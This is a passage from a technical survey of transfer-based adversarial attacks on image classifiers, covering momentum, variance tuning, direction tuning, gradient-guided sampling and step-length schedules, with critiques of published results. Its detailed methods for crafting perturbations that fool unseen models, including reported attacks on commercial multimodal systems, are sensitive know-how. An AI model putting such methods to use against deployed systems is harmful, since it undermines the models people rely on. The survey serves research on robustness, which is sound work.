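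The victim's loss can keep rising while alignment falls. As the formula for sign steps showed, a short step raises the victim's loss as long as the two models agree on the signs of more than half of the victim's total gradient. Falling alignment explains why later steps achieve less, but they would undo earlier progress only if the agreement dropped below half. Oscillation might also lower the alignment, since the surrogate's gradient changes sharply from step to step when the image jumps back and forth across a ridge.

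Their own attack, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), offers stronger evidence. It splits the surrogate into early layers $h$ and later layers $g$, and maximises the loss

$$J\Big(g\big(h(x) + \tfrac1\gamma\,[h(x') - h(x)]\big),\,y\Big), \qquad \gamma > 1 .$$

The later layers therefore receive a weaker perturbation, which disrupts them less. ILPD kept the gradients better aligned than I-FGSM did, especially after the first 20 iterations, and its success rate was 4 points higher at iteration 100.

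On ImageNet the gain was far larger. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, I-FGSM averaged 22.4% over 13 victims and ILPD averaged 57.1%. Both attacks ran for 100 iterations with steps of 1/255, so the difference must come from the gradients rather than the step length or iteration count. However, Li and colleagues did not measure whether ILPD also reduces reversals.

### Why a flat maximum might transfer

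Near a smooth peak at $x^*$, the surrogate's loss is roughly $J_{\max} - \tfrac12 k\,(x-x^*)^2$, where $k$ is the curvature. If the victim has the same peak shifted by a distance $s$, an image at $x^*$ falls short of the victim's maximum by $\tfrac12 k s^2$. This shortfall is proportional to the curvature, which is the argument for seeking flat maxima. The argument assumes that the victim has nearly the same peak in nearly the same place. That is reasonable after a small change to a network's parameters, but much less certain for two networks with different architectures.

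Qin and colleagues used this idea to build an attack called reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). It searches near the current image for the point where the attack does worst, then computes the gradient there. Improving the attack even at this worst point should move the image onto a broad plateau. After 400 iterations, RAP raised I-FGSM's average success rate on the same eleven pairs from 57.8% to 67.0%, and MI-FGSM's from 66.1% to 81.9%. After 10 iterations, it lowered both by more than 20 percentage points.

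In plots along random directions, the surrogate's loss looked flatter around the RAP examples. However, RAP searched for the worst point up to 12/255 away for I-FGSM and 16/255 away for MI-FGSM, about as far as the perturbation itself may go. That region is much wider than the immediate surroundings of a loss peak, so the gain may come from using gradients over a large area rather than from local flatness.

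In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) changed the surrogate but not the attack. They briefly retrained a ResNet-50 so that its predictions matched those of a separately trained ResNet-18. Perturbations computed on the retrained network transferred better and contained more of the coarse, low-frequency patterns that Ma and colleagues associate with features that different models share.

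For one image, they plotted the loss around both perturbations. The original perturbation was at a sharp maximum of the surrogate's loss, and the victim's loss barely rose there. The new one was on a flatter surface. They chose this image because the original perturbation had failed on the victim and the new one had succeeded, so the plot illustrates the idea but can't show how common such peaks are.

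A more informative result is an average over 1,000 images, in which the retraining cut the Euclidean length of the surrogate's gradient at attacked images from 0.453 to 0.171. But a smoother surrogate should also cause fewer harmful reversals, and a surrogate that shares more features with other models gives the attack fewer surrogate-specific features to fit. The better transfer is therefore consistent with all three explanations.

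### The bound on the victim's loss

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, tried to put the argument for flatness on a mathematical footing. They write of flat minima because they measure an attack by a risk $R$ that is high when the attack fails. Their theorem treats the $K$ surrogates as independent samples from one distribution of models and the victim as a sample from another. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of surrogates,

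$$R_{\text{victim}}(x') \le \max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} \hat R_{\text{surr}}(x'+v) + \frac{D}{c_1} + c_2 r + \sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\log\!\big(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big)+\dots}{2(K-1)}} .$$

The left side is the average risk over possible victims, and $\hat R_{\text{surr}}$ is the average over the attacker's surrogates. The maximum is the attack's worst result within a distance $\rho$ of the finished image, so it is low only if the attack works throughout that neighbourhood. $D$ measures how differently the two distributions of models respond to images whose surrogate risk is at most $r$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. In the last term, which accounts for the finite sample of surrogates, $d$ is the number of pixel values and the dots stand for terms that grow only logarithmically.

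This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, a type of guarantee that learning theory uses to relate performance on a sample to performance in general. It doesn't apply to the usual experiment with a single surrogate, because the last term divides by zero when $K=1$. For a 224 by 224 colour image and $\rho=\epsilon$, that term stays above 1 until the attacker has about 26,000 independent surrogates. In the simplest version of the theorem, the risk can't exceed 1, so with fewer surrogates the bound guarantees nothing. A larger $\rho$ shrinks the term, but then the attack has to work over a larger neighbourhood.

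The attacker also can't compute $D$ without the victim. In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest gap between average victim risk and average surrogate risk over all images that fool the surrogates well enough. The finished image is one of these, so its gap can't exceed $D$. This bound follows from the definition of $D$ and doesn't imply that the gap is small.

The bound therefore supports flatness only if the surrogates already resemble the victim. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sharpness alone can't guarantee good transfer, and their attack also collects surrogates that differ in architecture and training.

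### Deceptive flatness

Whether a region counts as flat depends on how an attack measures flatness. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two measures over a neighbourhood of radius $\xi$ around the finished image. The first is the largest rise in the attack's loss from that image to any point in the neighbourhood. A low loss here means the attack succeeds. The second is $\xi$ times the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood. They argue that attacks using either measure can settle in a region that looks flat but lies next to sharp changes in the loss, which they call deceptive flatness.

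Their main evidence for such regions is a diagram. If the neighbourhood is a Euclidean ball, the loss can't rise by more than the steepest gradient times the radius, so a truly small value of the gradient measure rules out any sharp rise inside it. An attack can still miss a sharp rise if it checks too few points or too small a neighbourhood. This is a real risk because practical attacks estimate both measures from a few samples.

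The remedy, the adversarial flatness attack (AFA), combines the two measures. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fooled six ordinary victims 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 79.0% for RAP and 87.0% for PGN, an attack that penalises steep gradients.

It is doubtful that this gain comes from avoiding deceptive flatness. For each of 20 random points around the image, AFA computes four gradients and combines them as

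$$g_0+g_1+g_2+g_3+\lambda\big[\beta(g_1-g_0)+(1-\beta)(g_3-g_2)\big].$$

The differences in the bracket are the flatness terms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to about 0.003, so each difference has less than 0.2% of the weight of a plain gradient. With these values, AFA amounts to averaging 80 gradients per iteration. A version without the added gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ did much worse.

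### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks are the best-known case in which more iterations help. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that targeted success rates on victim models level off only after far more iterations than the 20 or fewer that most earlier studies had used, following the practice for untargeted attacks.

The extra iterations helped only some attacks. Random resizing made a large difference, while momentum alone made almost none. Zhao and colleagues explain that momentum steadies the direction but doesn't make it more accurate for the target class. Random resizing makes the gradients less specific to the surrogate.

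Qin and colleagues' targeted results show the same difference at a fixed step of 2/255. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, plain I-FGSM never exceeded a 0.4% success rate within 400 iterations. An attack with momentum, random resizing and gradients smoothed over neighbouring pixels rose from 1.5% after 10 iterations to 12.1% after 100, then levelled off near 14%.

This pattern is hard to explain by oscillation. Random resizing should make gradient signs less consistent between iterations and so cause more reversals, yet it improves transfer. Fitting to the surrogate explains the pattern easily, because the attack can't exploit details that appear in only one resized version of the image when the surrogate keeps receiving different versions. The untargeted results also support this explanation, since random resizing raised I-FGSM's average from 45.5% to 62.1% after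 ten iterations, without momentum.

The choice of loss complicates the explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks transfer better when they raise the target class's score $z_t$ than when they lower the cross-entropy for that class. They point out that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $z_t$ is $-1+p_t$, which vanishes as the target's probability $p_t$ approaches 1, whereas the gradient of the simpler loss, $-z_t$, is always $-1$.

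But a sign step ignores the gradient's overall size. The direction that lowers the cross-entropy is

$$(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j\ne t}\frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,\nabla_x z_j\Big),$$

and the factor $1-p_t$ has no effect on the signs until it becomes too small for the computer to represent. The more important difference is probably the direction. Cross-entropy raises the target's score relative to its strongest rivals on the surrogate, and those rivals may differ on the victim. For the same reason, a loss whose gradients grow during the attack can't make sign steps overshoot by lengthening them, as Zhao and colleagues suggest happens with one earlier method.

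*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the class scores of 50 targeted examples on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead over other classes grew quickly in the first few iterations, whereas with the simpler loss it kept growing, and more of the examples fooled VGG-16. Pushing the surrogate further towards the target class therefore helped against the victim. This contradicts the simplest form of the fitting account, that a more thorough attack on the surrogate always transfers worse.

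Even targeted attacks reach a point where more iterations stop helping. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested six commercial multimodal models with 100 image pairs each. The average success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300. At 400 iterations it fell on all six models, to an average of 82.5%, but it rose again to 84.5% at 500. The success rate therefore seems to level off after 300 iterations rather than begin a decline.

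These attacks add iterations without shortening the steps, so they are consistent with the finding that short steps hurt transfer. They also show that using more gradients from the surrogate doesn't always make transfer worse.

### Which observations tell the accounts apart

Several of the best-known results fit all three explanations. Momentum reduces reversals, but it also averages out details that appear in only one gradient and can carry the image past a narrow peak. Variance tuning and other sampling methods in effect attack a blurred version of the surrogate's loss, which has fewer ridges, fewer details peculiar to that model and flatter peaks. So no one explanation is favored by the fact that VMI-FGSM gained from ten times as many iterations on two surrogates while MI-FGSM lost, or by the drop in success when $T$ rises under $\alpha=\epsilon/T$.

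The fixed-step results separate the explanations better. They suggest that the size of the perturbation matters and that fitting to the surrogate is not the whole explanation. The benefit of random resizing and the large gain from ILPD are evidence that oscillation is not the whole explanation either, since both attacks improve the gradient but neither is designed to reduce reversals. The evidence for sharp maxima is weaker, because the methods that search for flat regions also collect gradients from a wide area, which could explain their gains.

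A direct test would run I-FGSM at several step lengths, rescale every finished perturbation to the same size, and record the surrogate's and victim's losses throughout. With short steps, a lower surrogate loss would support oscillation, while a higher surrogate loss and a lower victim loss would support fitting. Measuring how quickly the surrogate's loss drops around each finished image would then show whether the images sit on sharp peaks.

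## Averaging several short steps inside one long step

Before moving the image, an attack can compute the surrogate's gradient at several nearby points and average the results. It then takes one step of the usual length in the averaged direction. The direction tuning attack (DTA) computes these gradients along a path of short trial steps, while an older method, variance tuning, computes them at random points around the image.

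### Variance tuning

Wang and He create $N$ neighbours $x^i$ of an image $x$ by adding random noise of up to $\beta\epsilon$ to each pixel value. They define the image's "gradient variance" as the average gradient at these neighbours minus the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(x^i,y) - \nabla_x J(x,y).$$

Despite the name, $V$ doesn't measure spread. It is a vector that gives the difference between two gradients. VMI-FGSM adds it to the next iteration's gradient as a correction:

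$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)+v_t}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)+v_t\|_1}, \qquad v_{t+1}=V(x_t), \qquad v_0=0.$$

The attack then takes its usual sign step. With $N=20$ and $\beta=1.5$, the neighbours differ from the image by up to 24 pixel levels, which is more than the whole perturbation budget of 16.

The idea comes from methods such as SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient), which train networks on random samples of data and correct each gradient for the resulting noise. MI-FGSM's gradient has no such noise, because it always comes from the same network and the exact current image. The correction must therefore help in some other way.

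Adding up the terms shows what the attack actually follows. Write $A_t$ for the average gradient at the neighbours of $x_t$, set $\mu=1$, and ignore the normalisation. The first iteration contributes $\nabla J(x_0)$. The next contributes $\nabla J(x_1) + A_0 - \nabla J(x_0)$, which cancels the first gradient. In general, the running total is

$$g_{t+1} = A_0 + A_1 + \dots + A_{t-1} + \nabla_x J(x_t,y).$$

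VMI-FGSM is therefore roughly MI-FGSM with neighbourhood averages in place of gradients, plus one ordinary gradient from the current image. The normalisation prevents exact cancellation.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 40.6% to 66.7% on three ordinarily trained victim models, and from 10.7% to 27.2% on three adversarially trained ones. When Wang and He added variance tuning to a stronger attack that resizes, shifts and dims the image, the average rose by only 5 points on the ordinarily trained models but by 16 on the adversarially trained ones.

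Even a small neighbourhood ($\beta=0.2$, or noise of up to 3.2 levels) helped considerably. Success on ordinary victims peaked at $\beta=1.5$, while success on adversarially trained victims was still rising there. Beyond 20 neighbours, success rose only slowly.

### The direction tuning attack

DTA takes its samples along a short path that starts at the current image. In each iteration, it copies the image and the momentum total to $x_{t,0}=x_t$ and $g_{t,0}=g_t$. It then repeats three operations $K$ times, for $k=0,\dots,K-1$:

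$$x^{nes}_{t,k} = x_{t,k} + \alpha\mu_1 g_{t,k},$$

$$g_{t,k+1} = \mu_2\, g_{t,k} + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{nes}_{t,k},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{nes}_{t,k},y)\|_1},$$

$$x_{t,k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big\{x_{t,k}+\frac{\alpha}{K}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t,k+1})\Big\}.$$

In words, it looks ahead from the trial image, computes a gradient there, and moves the trial image by a short step of $\alpha/K$. After $K$ trial steps, the attack discards the trial image and returns to $x_t$. It adds the average of the trial gradients to the momentum and takes one long step:

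$$g_{t+1} = \mu_1 g_t + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{t,k}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

The real step is the usual 1.6 levels, and Yang and colleagues use $K=10$, so each trial step is 0.16 levels long. For DTA they set $\mu_2=0$, so each trial step follows only the newest gradient. With $K=1$ and $\mu_2=0$, the attack is the same as NI-FGSM.

The look-ahead uses the full step length $\alpha$, not $\alpha/K$. If the code scales gradients so that the average absolute entry is 1, as NI-FGSM's results suggest, the attack typically measures each gradient about 1.6 levels beyond the trial image. This distance is ten times the length of a trial step, so the gradients come from a region somewhat ahead of the path.

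The combined attack, VDTA, applies variance tuning at every trial step, with 20 random neighbours each time. It also sets $\mu_2=0.8$, so the average of the trial gradients, which start from $g_t$, contains part of the old momentum. The attack adds this average to the momentum it already has, so with $K=10$ the old momentum grows by a factor of about 1.36 per iteration. If the code follows the published formulas, the gradients from the first iteration end up with about 16 times the weight of those from the tenth. This could account for some of VDTA's advantage, because early directions may transfer best, as the one-step results with ResNet-18 suggested.

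### A worked example with three trial steps

Suppose that $K=3$ and that the trial gradients for two pixels are $(0.5,\,0.5)$, $(0.8,\,-0.2)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.4)$. The absolute entries of each already add up to 1. Leaving momentum aside, we can compare three ways of updating the image:

| Update | Movement | Cosine with the short-step path |
|---|---|---|
| Three short steps of $\alpha/3$ | $\alpha(1,\,-\tfrac13)$ | 1 |
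| One ordinary step, using the first gradient | $\alpha(1,\,1)$ | 0.45 |
| One step, using the averaged gradient | $\alpha(1,\,-1)$ | 0.89 |

Yang and colleagues argue that DTA combines the direction of the short steps with the distance of a long one. It does so in this example, where the averaged update points much closer to the short-step path than the ordinary update does, and covers a Euclidean distance of $1.41\alpha$ instead of $1.05\alpha$.

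They also say that averaging cancels the oscillating part of the gradients. The average here is $(0.633,\,-0.033)$, so the second pixel's gradients have almost cancelled. But the sign function then moves that pixel by the full $\alpha$, as far as the first. The update is therefore 42 degrees away from the averaged gradient, and the sign of a tiny remainder determines which way the second pixel moves. If the third gradient were $(0.75,\,-0.25)$, the remainder would be positive and DTA would make the ordinary update $\alpha(1,1)$, although the short steps would still end at $\alpha(1,-\tfrac13)$.

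Momentum reduces this problem after the first iteration, because a pixel whose trial gradients cancel usually follows the direction of its earlier gradients.

The averaged update isn't always closer to the path than the ordinary update, and Yang and colleagues claim only that it is in "most cases". With the gradients $(0.9,\,0.1)$, $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $(0.5,\,-0.5)$, the short steps end at $\alpha(1,\tfrac13)$. The averaged update is $\alpha(1,-1)$, because the one large negative entry in the second coordinate outweighs the two small positive ones. Its cosine with the path is 0.45, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary update. The sign step closest to the path moves each pixel in the direction that most of its trial steps took.

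Staying close to this path may not be desirable, since attacks that take only short steps often transfer badly. If they do so because they follow details peculiar to the surrogate, and not just because they cover too little distance, a long step in their average direction would also transfer badly unless the averaging removes those details.

Averaging gradients from both sides of the crest also lets DTA climb the sharp ridge where plain sign steps get stuck. But MI-FGSM can climb it too, so such ridges don't explain why DTA does better than other momentum attacks.

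### Success rates of DTA and VDTA

Yang and colleagues tested the attacks at the standard settings on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their test models classified correctly. The table shows average success rates on five ordinary victim models and eight defended ones.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to ordinary victims | ResNet-50 to defended victims | Inception-v3 to ordinary victims | Inception-v3 to defended victims |
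|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | 75.7% | 56.4% | 47.4% | 44.5% |
| DTA | 87.7% | 65.2% | 56.6% | 50.7% |
| VNI-FGSM | 87.9% | 69.1% | 62.1% | 54.6% |
| VDTA | 93.3% | 76.2% | 67.9% | 59.6% |

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, DTA reached 82.9% on ordinary victims, slightly more than VNI-FGSM's 81.9%, and VDTA reached 88.9%.

With ResNet-50 as the source model, DTA and VNI-FGSM have almost the same average success rate, but each does better on different victims. DTA fooled the closely related ResNet-152 more often than VNI-FGSM did (97.2% against 95.6%) and Inception-v3 less often (72.1% against 74.7%).

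The difference is larger on the defended victims. Six of the defences alter the image, for example by compressing it or adding noise, before the network MobileNet-v2 classifies it. On these, DTA gained 11 points over NI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM gained 13. On the other two victims, which are adversarially trained networks, DTA gained only 3 points over NI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM gained 11. Gradients from close to the image therefore seem to help little against adversarially trained victims. This fits Wang and He's finding that wider neighbourhoods kept improving results on such networks.

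VDTA scored highest on Yang and colleagues' cosine measure, ahead of DTA, which beat I-FGSM and its variants. Success rates on VGG-16 follow the same order, with 94.6% for VDTA, 90.0% for DTA and 80.0% for NI-FGSM.

But averaging can raise this cosine wherever the gradients come from. Suppose that each surrogate gradient is the victim's direction plus independent noise $r$ times as long. The expected cosine for an average of $K$ gradients is then about

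$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2/K}} .$$

With $r=3$, the cosine is 0.32 for one gradient and 0.73 for an average of ten. The real gain should be smaller, because trial points so close together share much of their noise. A higher cosine also doesn't show that a path of short steps is a particularly good place to sample.

The success rate rose as $K$ went from 1 to 20, and $K=2$ was already clearly better than $K=1$. A larger $K$ shortens the trial steps, so the path never extends more than one full step from the image. Yang and colleagues chose $K=10$ to limit computation. They tuned $K$ on five victim models under the same setup as the main test, which may slightly inflate the results.

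### Combining DTA with other methods

Random resizing changes the ranking. With it, DTA reaches 97.1% from ResNet-50, compared with 95.2% for VDTA, 92.5% for VNI-FGSM and 87.8% for NI-FGSM, even though VDTA uses 20 times as many gradients as DTA.

Each trial gradient presumably comes from a differently resized image, so DTA averages over ten versions per iteration while NI-FGSM uses only one. With that much variety, heavy pixel noise may no longer help. Results with two non-random transformations support this explanation. DTA scored slightly below VNI-FGSM when the attacks used a fixed set of dimmed copies (94.8% against 95.4%), and well below it when they smoothed the gradient over neighbouring pixels (86.9% against 92.8%).

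DTA also improved an attack called More Bayesian, which fine-tunes the surrogate into a collection of slightly different models. At a budget of 8/255, adding DTA raised the average success rate from 94.8% to 97.7%, while adding NI-FGSM lowered it to 78.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to "bad convergence" but don't specify which loss failed to converge.

They also propose network pruning, which temporarily removes part of the surrogate. Before each update, the attack ranks the neurons in the last feature layer by importance and removes the least important 90%. It estimates a neuron's importance by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the neuron's output, $|\partial J/\partial f|$. One pass through the network gives this value for all neurons, which is faster than measuring importance directly by removing each neuron in turn and recomputing the loss.

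This is a rough substitute. Removing a neuron changes the loss by approximately $|f\cdot\partial J/\partial f|$, so removing one whose output is zero has no effect, however large its gradient.

With ResNet-50 as the source model, pruning raised DTA's average success rate from 87.7% to 89.3% and VDTA's from 93.3% to 94.5%, although DTA with pruning fooled Inception-v3 slightly less often. Pruning also lowered VDTA's average from 95.0% to 93.1% when the attack used the skip gradient method, which favours gradients that pass through a ResNet's shortcut connections. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to removing too much of the network.

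They think pruning reduces oscillation by smoothing the surrogate's decision boundary, but they support this only with success rates. They also suggest that pruning makes the attack concentrate on the most important features, which would explain the gain without any change in oscillation.

### How much comes from extra gradients

Of the attacks in the table, NI-FGSM computes 10 gradients per image, DTA 100, VNI-FGSM about 200 and VDTA about 2,000. When ResNet-50 is the source model, DTA matches VNI-FGSM using about half as many gradients, which is probably the best argument for using it. VDTA adds 5.6 points to DTA's result but needs about 20 times as many gradients.

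When Yang and colleagues equalized compute by giving the older attacks ten times as many iterations, VDTA's lead over VNI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the source model shrank from 5.4 points to 3.1 (93.3% against 90.2%). With VGG-16 as the source, its lead over the best older attack fell from 7.0 points to 2.6.

For Inception-v3, by contrast, the longer run made VNI-FGSM worse. VDTA leads by 8.0 points with equal compute, but an attacker could stop VNI-FGSM after the usual ten iterations, which reduces the lead to 5.8 points.

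The same problem affects the comparison between DTA and NI-FGSM. At equal compute, DTA's lead on attacks transferred from ResNet-50 grows from 12.0 to 17.7 points. This is because NI-FGSM's extra gradients go into more iterations, presumably with much shorter steps, and these iterations lower its success rate. A fairer test would keep NI-FGSM's ten steps of 1.6 and average ten gradients from random points near the image at each step. If DTA still had the higher success rate, its lead would be due to the short-step path.

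### A path, a line or a neighbourhood

Two related attacks come closer to such a test, because their developers varied where the samples lie. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, sample along a straight line. Their attack, EMI-FGSM, computes gradients at

$$\bar x_t^{\,i} = x_t + c_i\,\bar g_{t-1},$$

where $\bar g_{t-1}$ is the average gradient from the previous iteration and the 11 coefficients $c_i$ are evenly spaced from $-7$ to 7. The line runs through the current image in both directions. The attack adds the average of the 11 gradients to the momentum and takes an ordinary sign step.

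They also tested a simpler version that, like NI-FGSM, computes only one gradient per iteration, but looks ahead along the previous gradient instead of the accumulated momentum. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it averaged 56.1% on three ordinary victims, compared with 47.8% for NI-FGSM. Choosing a better lookahead point therefore gained about 8 percentage points without extra gradients. With $\mu_2=0$, DTA also looks ahead along the latest gradient from its second trial step onward, which may be one reason $K=2$ already helped.

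EMI-FGSM itself reached 67.4% on the same victims and 17.0% on three adversarially trained ones. VMI-FGSM reached 66.7% and 27.2% in a separate paper, but the two papers report nearly identical results for MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, so the comparison is reasonable. EMI-FGSM's sampling along a line matches VMI-FGSM's variance tuning on ordinary victims with about half as many gradients, but it does much worse on adversarially trained ones. DTA also does much worse on those.

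Wang, Lin and colleagues then tried placing the points elsewhere. Points along the accumulated momentum gave considerably lower success rates than points along the previous gradient. Random points around the image also gave considerably lower rates on ordinary victim models, but slightly higher rates on adversarially trained ones. These random points were within one step length (1.6 levels) of the image, whereas variance tuning samples points up to 24 levels away, so the result doesn't show that sampling along a line is better than sampling a wide neighbourhood.

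Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, made the comparison with a wide neighbourhood. Their attack, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), computes 20 gradients $\tilde g_1,\dots,\tilde g_{20}$ per iteration at the points

$$\hat x_i = x_t + |p_i|\odot\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_{i-1}).$$

Each entry of $|p_i|$ is a random distance between 0 and 32 pixel levels. The signs come from the gradient at the previous sample, except for the first sample, which uses random signs. Every sample starts again from $x_t$, so the points don't form a path as DTA's do.

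In their ablation, images made on ResNet-50 attacked eight other networks. All three versions averaged gradients from an inner loop, and only the way of choosing the points differed:

| Direction of the samples | Average ASR on eight victims |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.7% |
| Sum of the earlier sample gradients | 58.8% |
| Previous sample's gradient (GGS) | 79.9% |

This is strong evidence that the location of the samples matters as well as their number. It also agrees with the earlier finding that the latest gradient is a better guide than an accumulated one. Niu and colleagues explain that a running sum makes all the later samples depend on the first few, which may be poor. The later gradients then closely resemble the average and add little information, whereas under GGS they vary more.

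If the surrogate's loss were quadratic around the image, its gradient would change linearly with position, so the average of several gradients would equal the gradient at the samples' average position. The table gives that position for each method, which allows a comparison under this simplified model.

| Method | Where the samples lie | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Variance tuning | Randomly, up to 24 levels away in each pixel value | The image itself |
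| EMI-FGSM | On a line through the image | The image itself |
| DTA | Along a path of up to 1.6 levels | Up to 0.7 levels ahead, plus the look-ahead |
| GGS | Up to 32 levels away, in the direction of the last gradient's signs | Up to 16 levels ahead |

On a quadratic loss, EMI-FGSM would behave exactly like MI-FGSM, and variance tuning would change nothing on average, so their gains must come from finer structure in the loss, such as kinks and small bumps, which averaging smooths out. DTA and GGS can also gain from measuring the gradient further uphill. GGS measures it much further ahead than DTA, often beyond the region where the final image is allowed to lie. A real network's loss won't be quadratic over such distances, so the table only indicates what kind of information each average contains.

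In the main test, Niu and colleagues compared GGS with eight other attacks, including VMI-FGSM, GRA and PGN. Averaged over the eight victims, the results were:

| Surrogate | VMI-FGSM | GRA | PGN | GGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.1% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 79.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 46.1% | 56.6% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| Vision transformer | 53.9% | 68.8% | 72.3% | 81.3% |

Extra computation doesn't explain these gains. GGS processed 4.9 images per second on ResNet-50, about as many as VMI-FGSM and GRA and twice as many as PGN. MI-FGSM, which computes one gradient per iteration, processed 43.5.

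The advantage extends to targeted attacks, though the success rates are low. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the eight victim models assigned the intended wrong class to 8.5% of GGS images on average, compared with 1.5% of PGN images. Niu and colleagues also generated images using three surrogates together and asked five commercial multimodal models from 2024 whether each image matched its true label. The models recognised 79.2% of the clean images, 56.8% of those altered by PGN and 47.5% of those altered by GGS.

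Other attacks sometimes outperform GGS. A separate test with ten random seeds compared it with another sampling attack, neighbourhood conditional sampling. GGS did clearly better with ResNet-50 or the vision transformer as the surrogate, but slightly worse with Inception-v3 (69.6% against 70.4%, counting the surrogate among the targets). GRA and PGN also did better than GGS against a defence that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the perturbation.

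Niu and colleagues did not include DTA among their baselines. DTA averaged 41.2% from ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, but against a different set of victim models, so that figure can't be compared with GGS's 79.9%. A direct comparison would need to give both attacks the same number of gradients and vary how far ahead they sample, since GGS may do well mainly because it samples further from the image.

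## Shrinking or scheduling the step length

DTA and the other averaging attacks compute extra gradients for each step but don't change the step length. Another group mostly computes one gradient per iteration and changes the step length during the run. Some of these attacks follow a schedule fixed in advance, while others compute a separate length for each pixel from the gradients so far.

### Schedules fixed in advance

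Because one or two steps on ResNet-18 transferred better than four or five, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried spending more of the budget near the original image. Counting iterations from $i=0$ to $T-1$, they made the step lengths proportional to one of four decreasing sequences:

$$\ln(T-i),\qquad T-i,\qquad (T-i)^2,\qquad e^{T-i}.$$

They divided each sequence by its sum, so the steps still add up to $\epsilon$. With ten iterations and a budget of 16, the formulas give these step lengths in pixel levels:

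| Schedule | 1st step | 2nd step | 5th step | 10th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Logarithmic | 2.44 | 2.33 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Linear | 2.91 | 2.62 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Power | 4.16 | 3.37 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Exponential | 10.11 | 3.72 | 0.19 | 0.001 |

The average gains over constant steps were small, at 2.66, 2.75, 2.98 and 2.72 percentage points. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame the large gap between the first and last step lengths, which leaves the last iterations with almost no effect. This is probably not the main problem, because the gentler schedules did not do clearly better. The logarithmic and exponential gains differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the ninth logarithmic step is still 0.73 levels long and the last five exponential steps together move a pixel by only 0.1 levels.

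Under the exponential schedule, the first step is longer than all the later ones combined, so later steps can move a pixel back toward its original value but not past it. Except for pixels close to black or white, where clipping interferes, every pixel ends between 4.2 and 16 levels from its original value, in the same direction as under FGSM. The two perturbations therefore have the same signs and differ only in size, but FGSM's transfers better. The later steps must reduce transfer either by shrinking the perturbation overall or through which pixels they shrink it at.

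Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, tested schedules on seven attacks with 10,000 ImageNet images and VGG-16 as the surrogate. They replaced the power sequence with an inverse power, $1/i^p$. One of the attacks, GIMI-FGSM, builds up momentum in a few trial iterations before the real run starts. The average success rates after ten iterations were:

| Attack | Constant | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential | Inverse power |
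|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 35.9% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| PI-FGSM | 60.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 52.1% | 56.1% |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5% | 73.9% | 70.3% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| GIMI-FGSM | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.9% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

They write that scheduling "consistently improves" all seven attacks, which is true only if the attacker picks the best schedule for each attack. Seven of the 28 combinations lowered the success rate, and the average gain across all 28 was half a point. The largest drop was in PI-FGSM, from 60.2% to 52.1% under the exponential schedule. PI-FGSM keeps a running total of each pixel's movement, and a very long first step probably dominates that total for the rest of the run.

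The benefit also shrinks when each attack runs at its best settings instead of the default ten iterations. VMI-FGSM then reaches 73.8% with constant steps and 74.1% with logarithmic steps, a gain of 0.3 points instead of 4.4. Across the seven attacks, the best schedule adds 1.3 points on average.

The exponential column supports the comparison with FGSM. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM all take the same first step because momentum and variance tuning start at zero. Under this schedule, their final perturbations should have the same signs at nearly every pixel, yet their success rates range from 37.8% to 71.1%. The distance each pixel moves therefore has a large effect on the success rate, even when the direction is the same.

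### Increasing steps and a dual example

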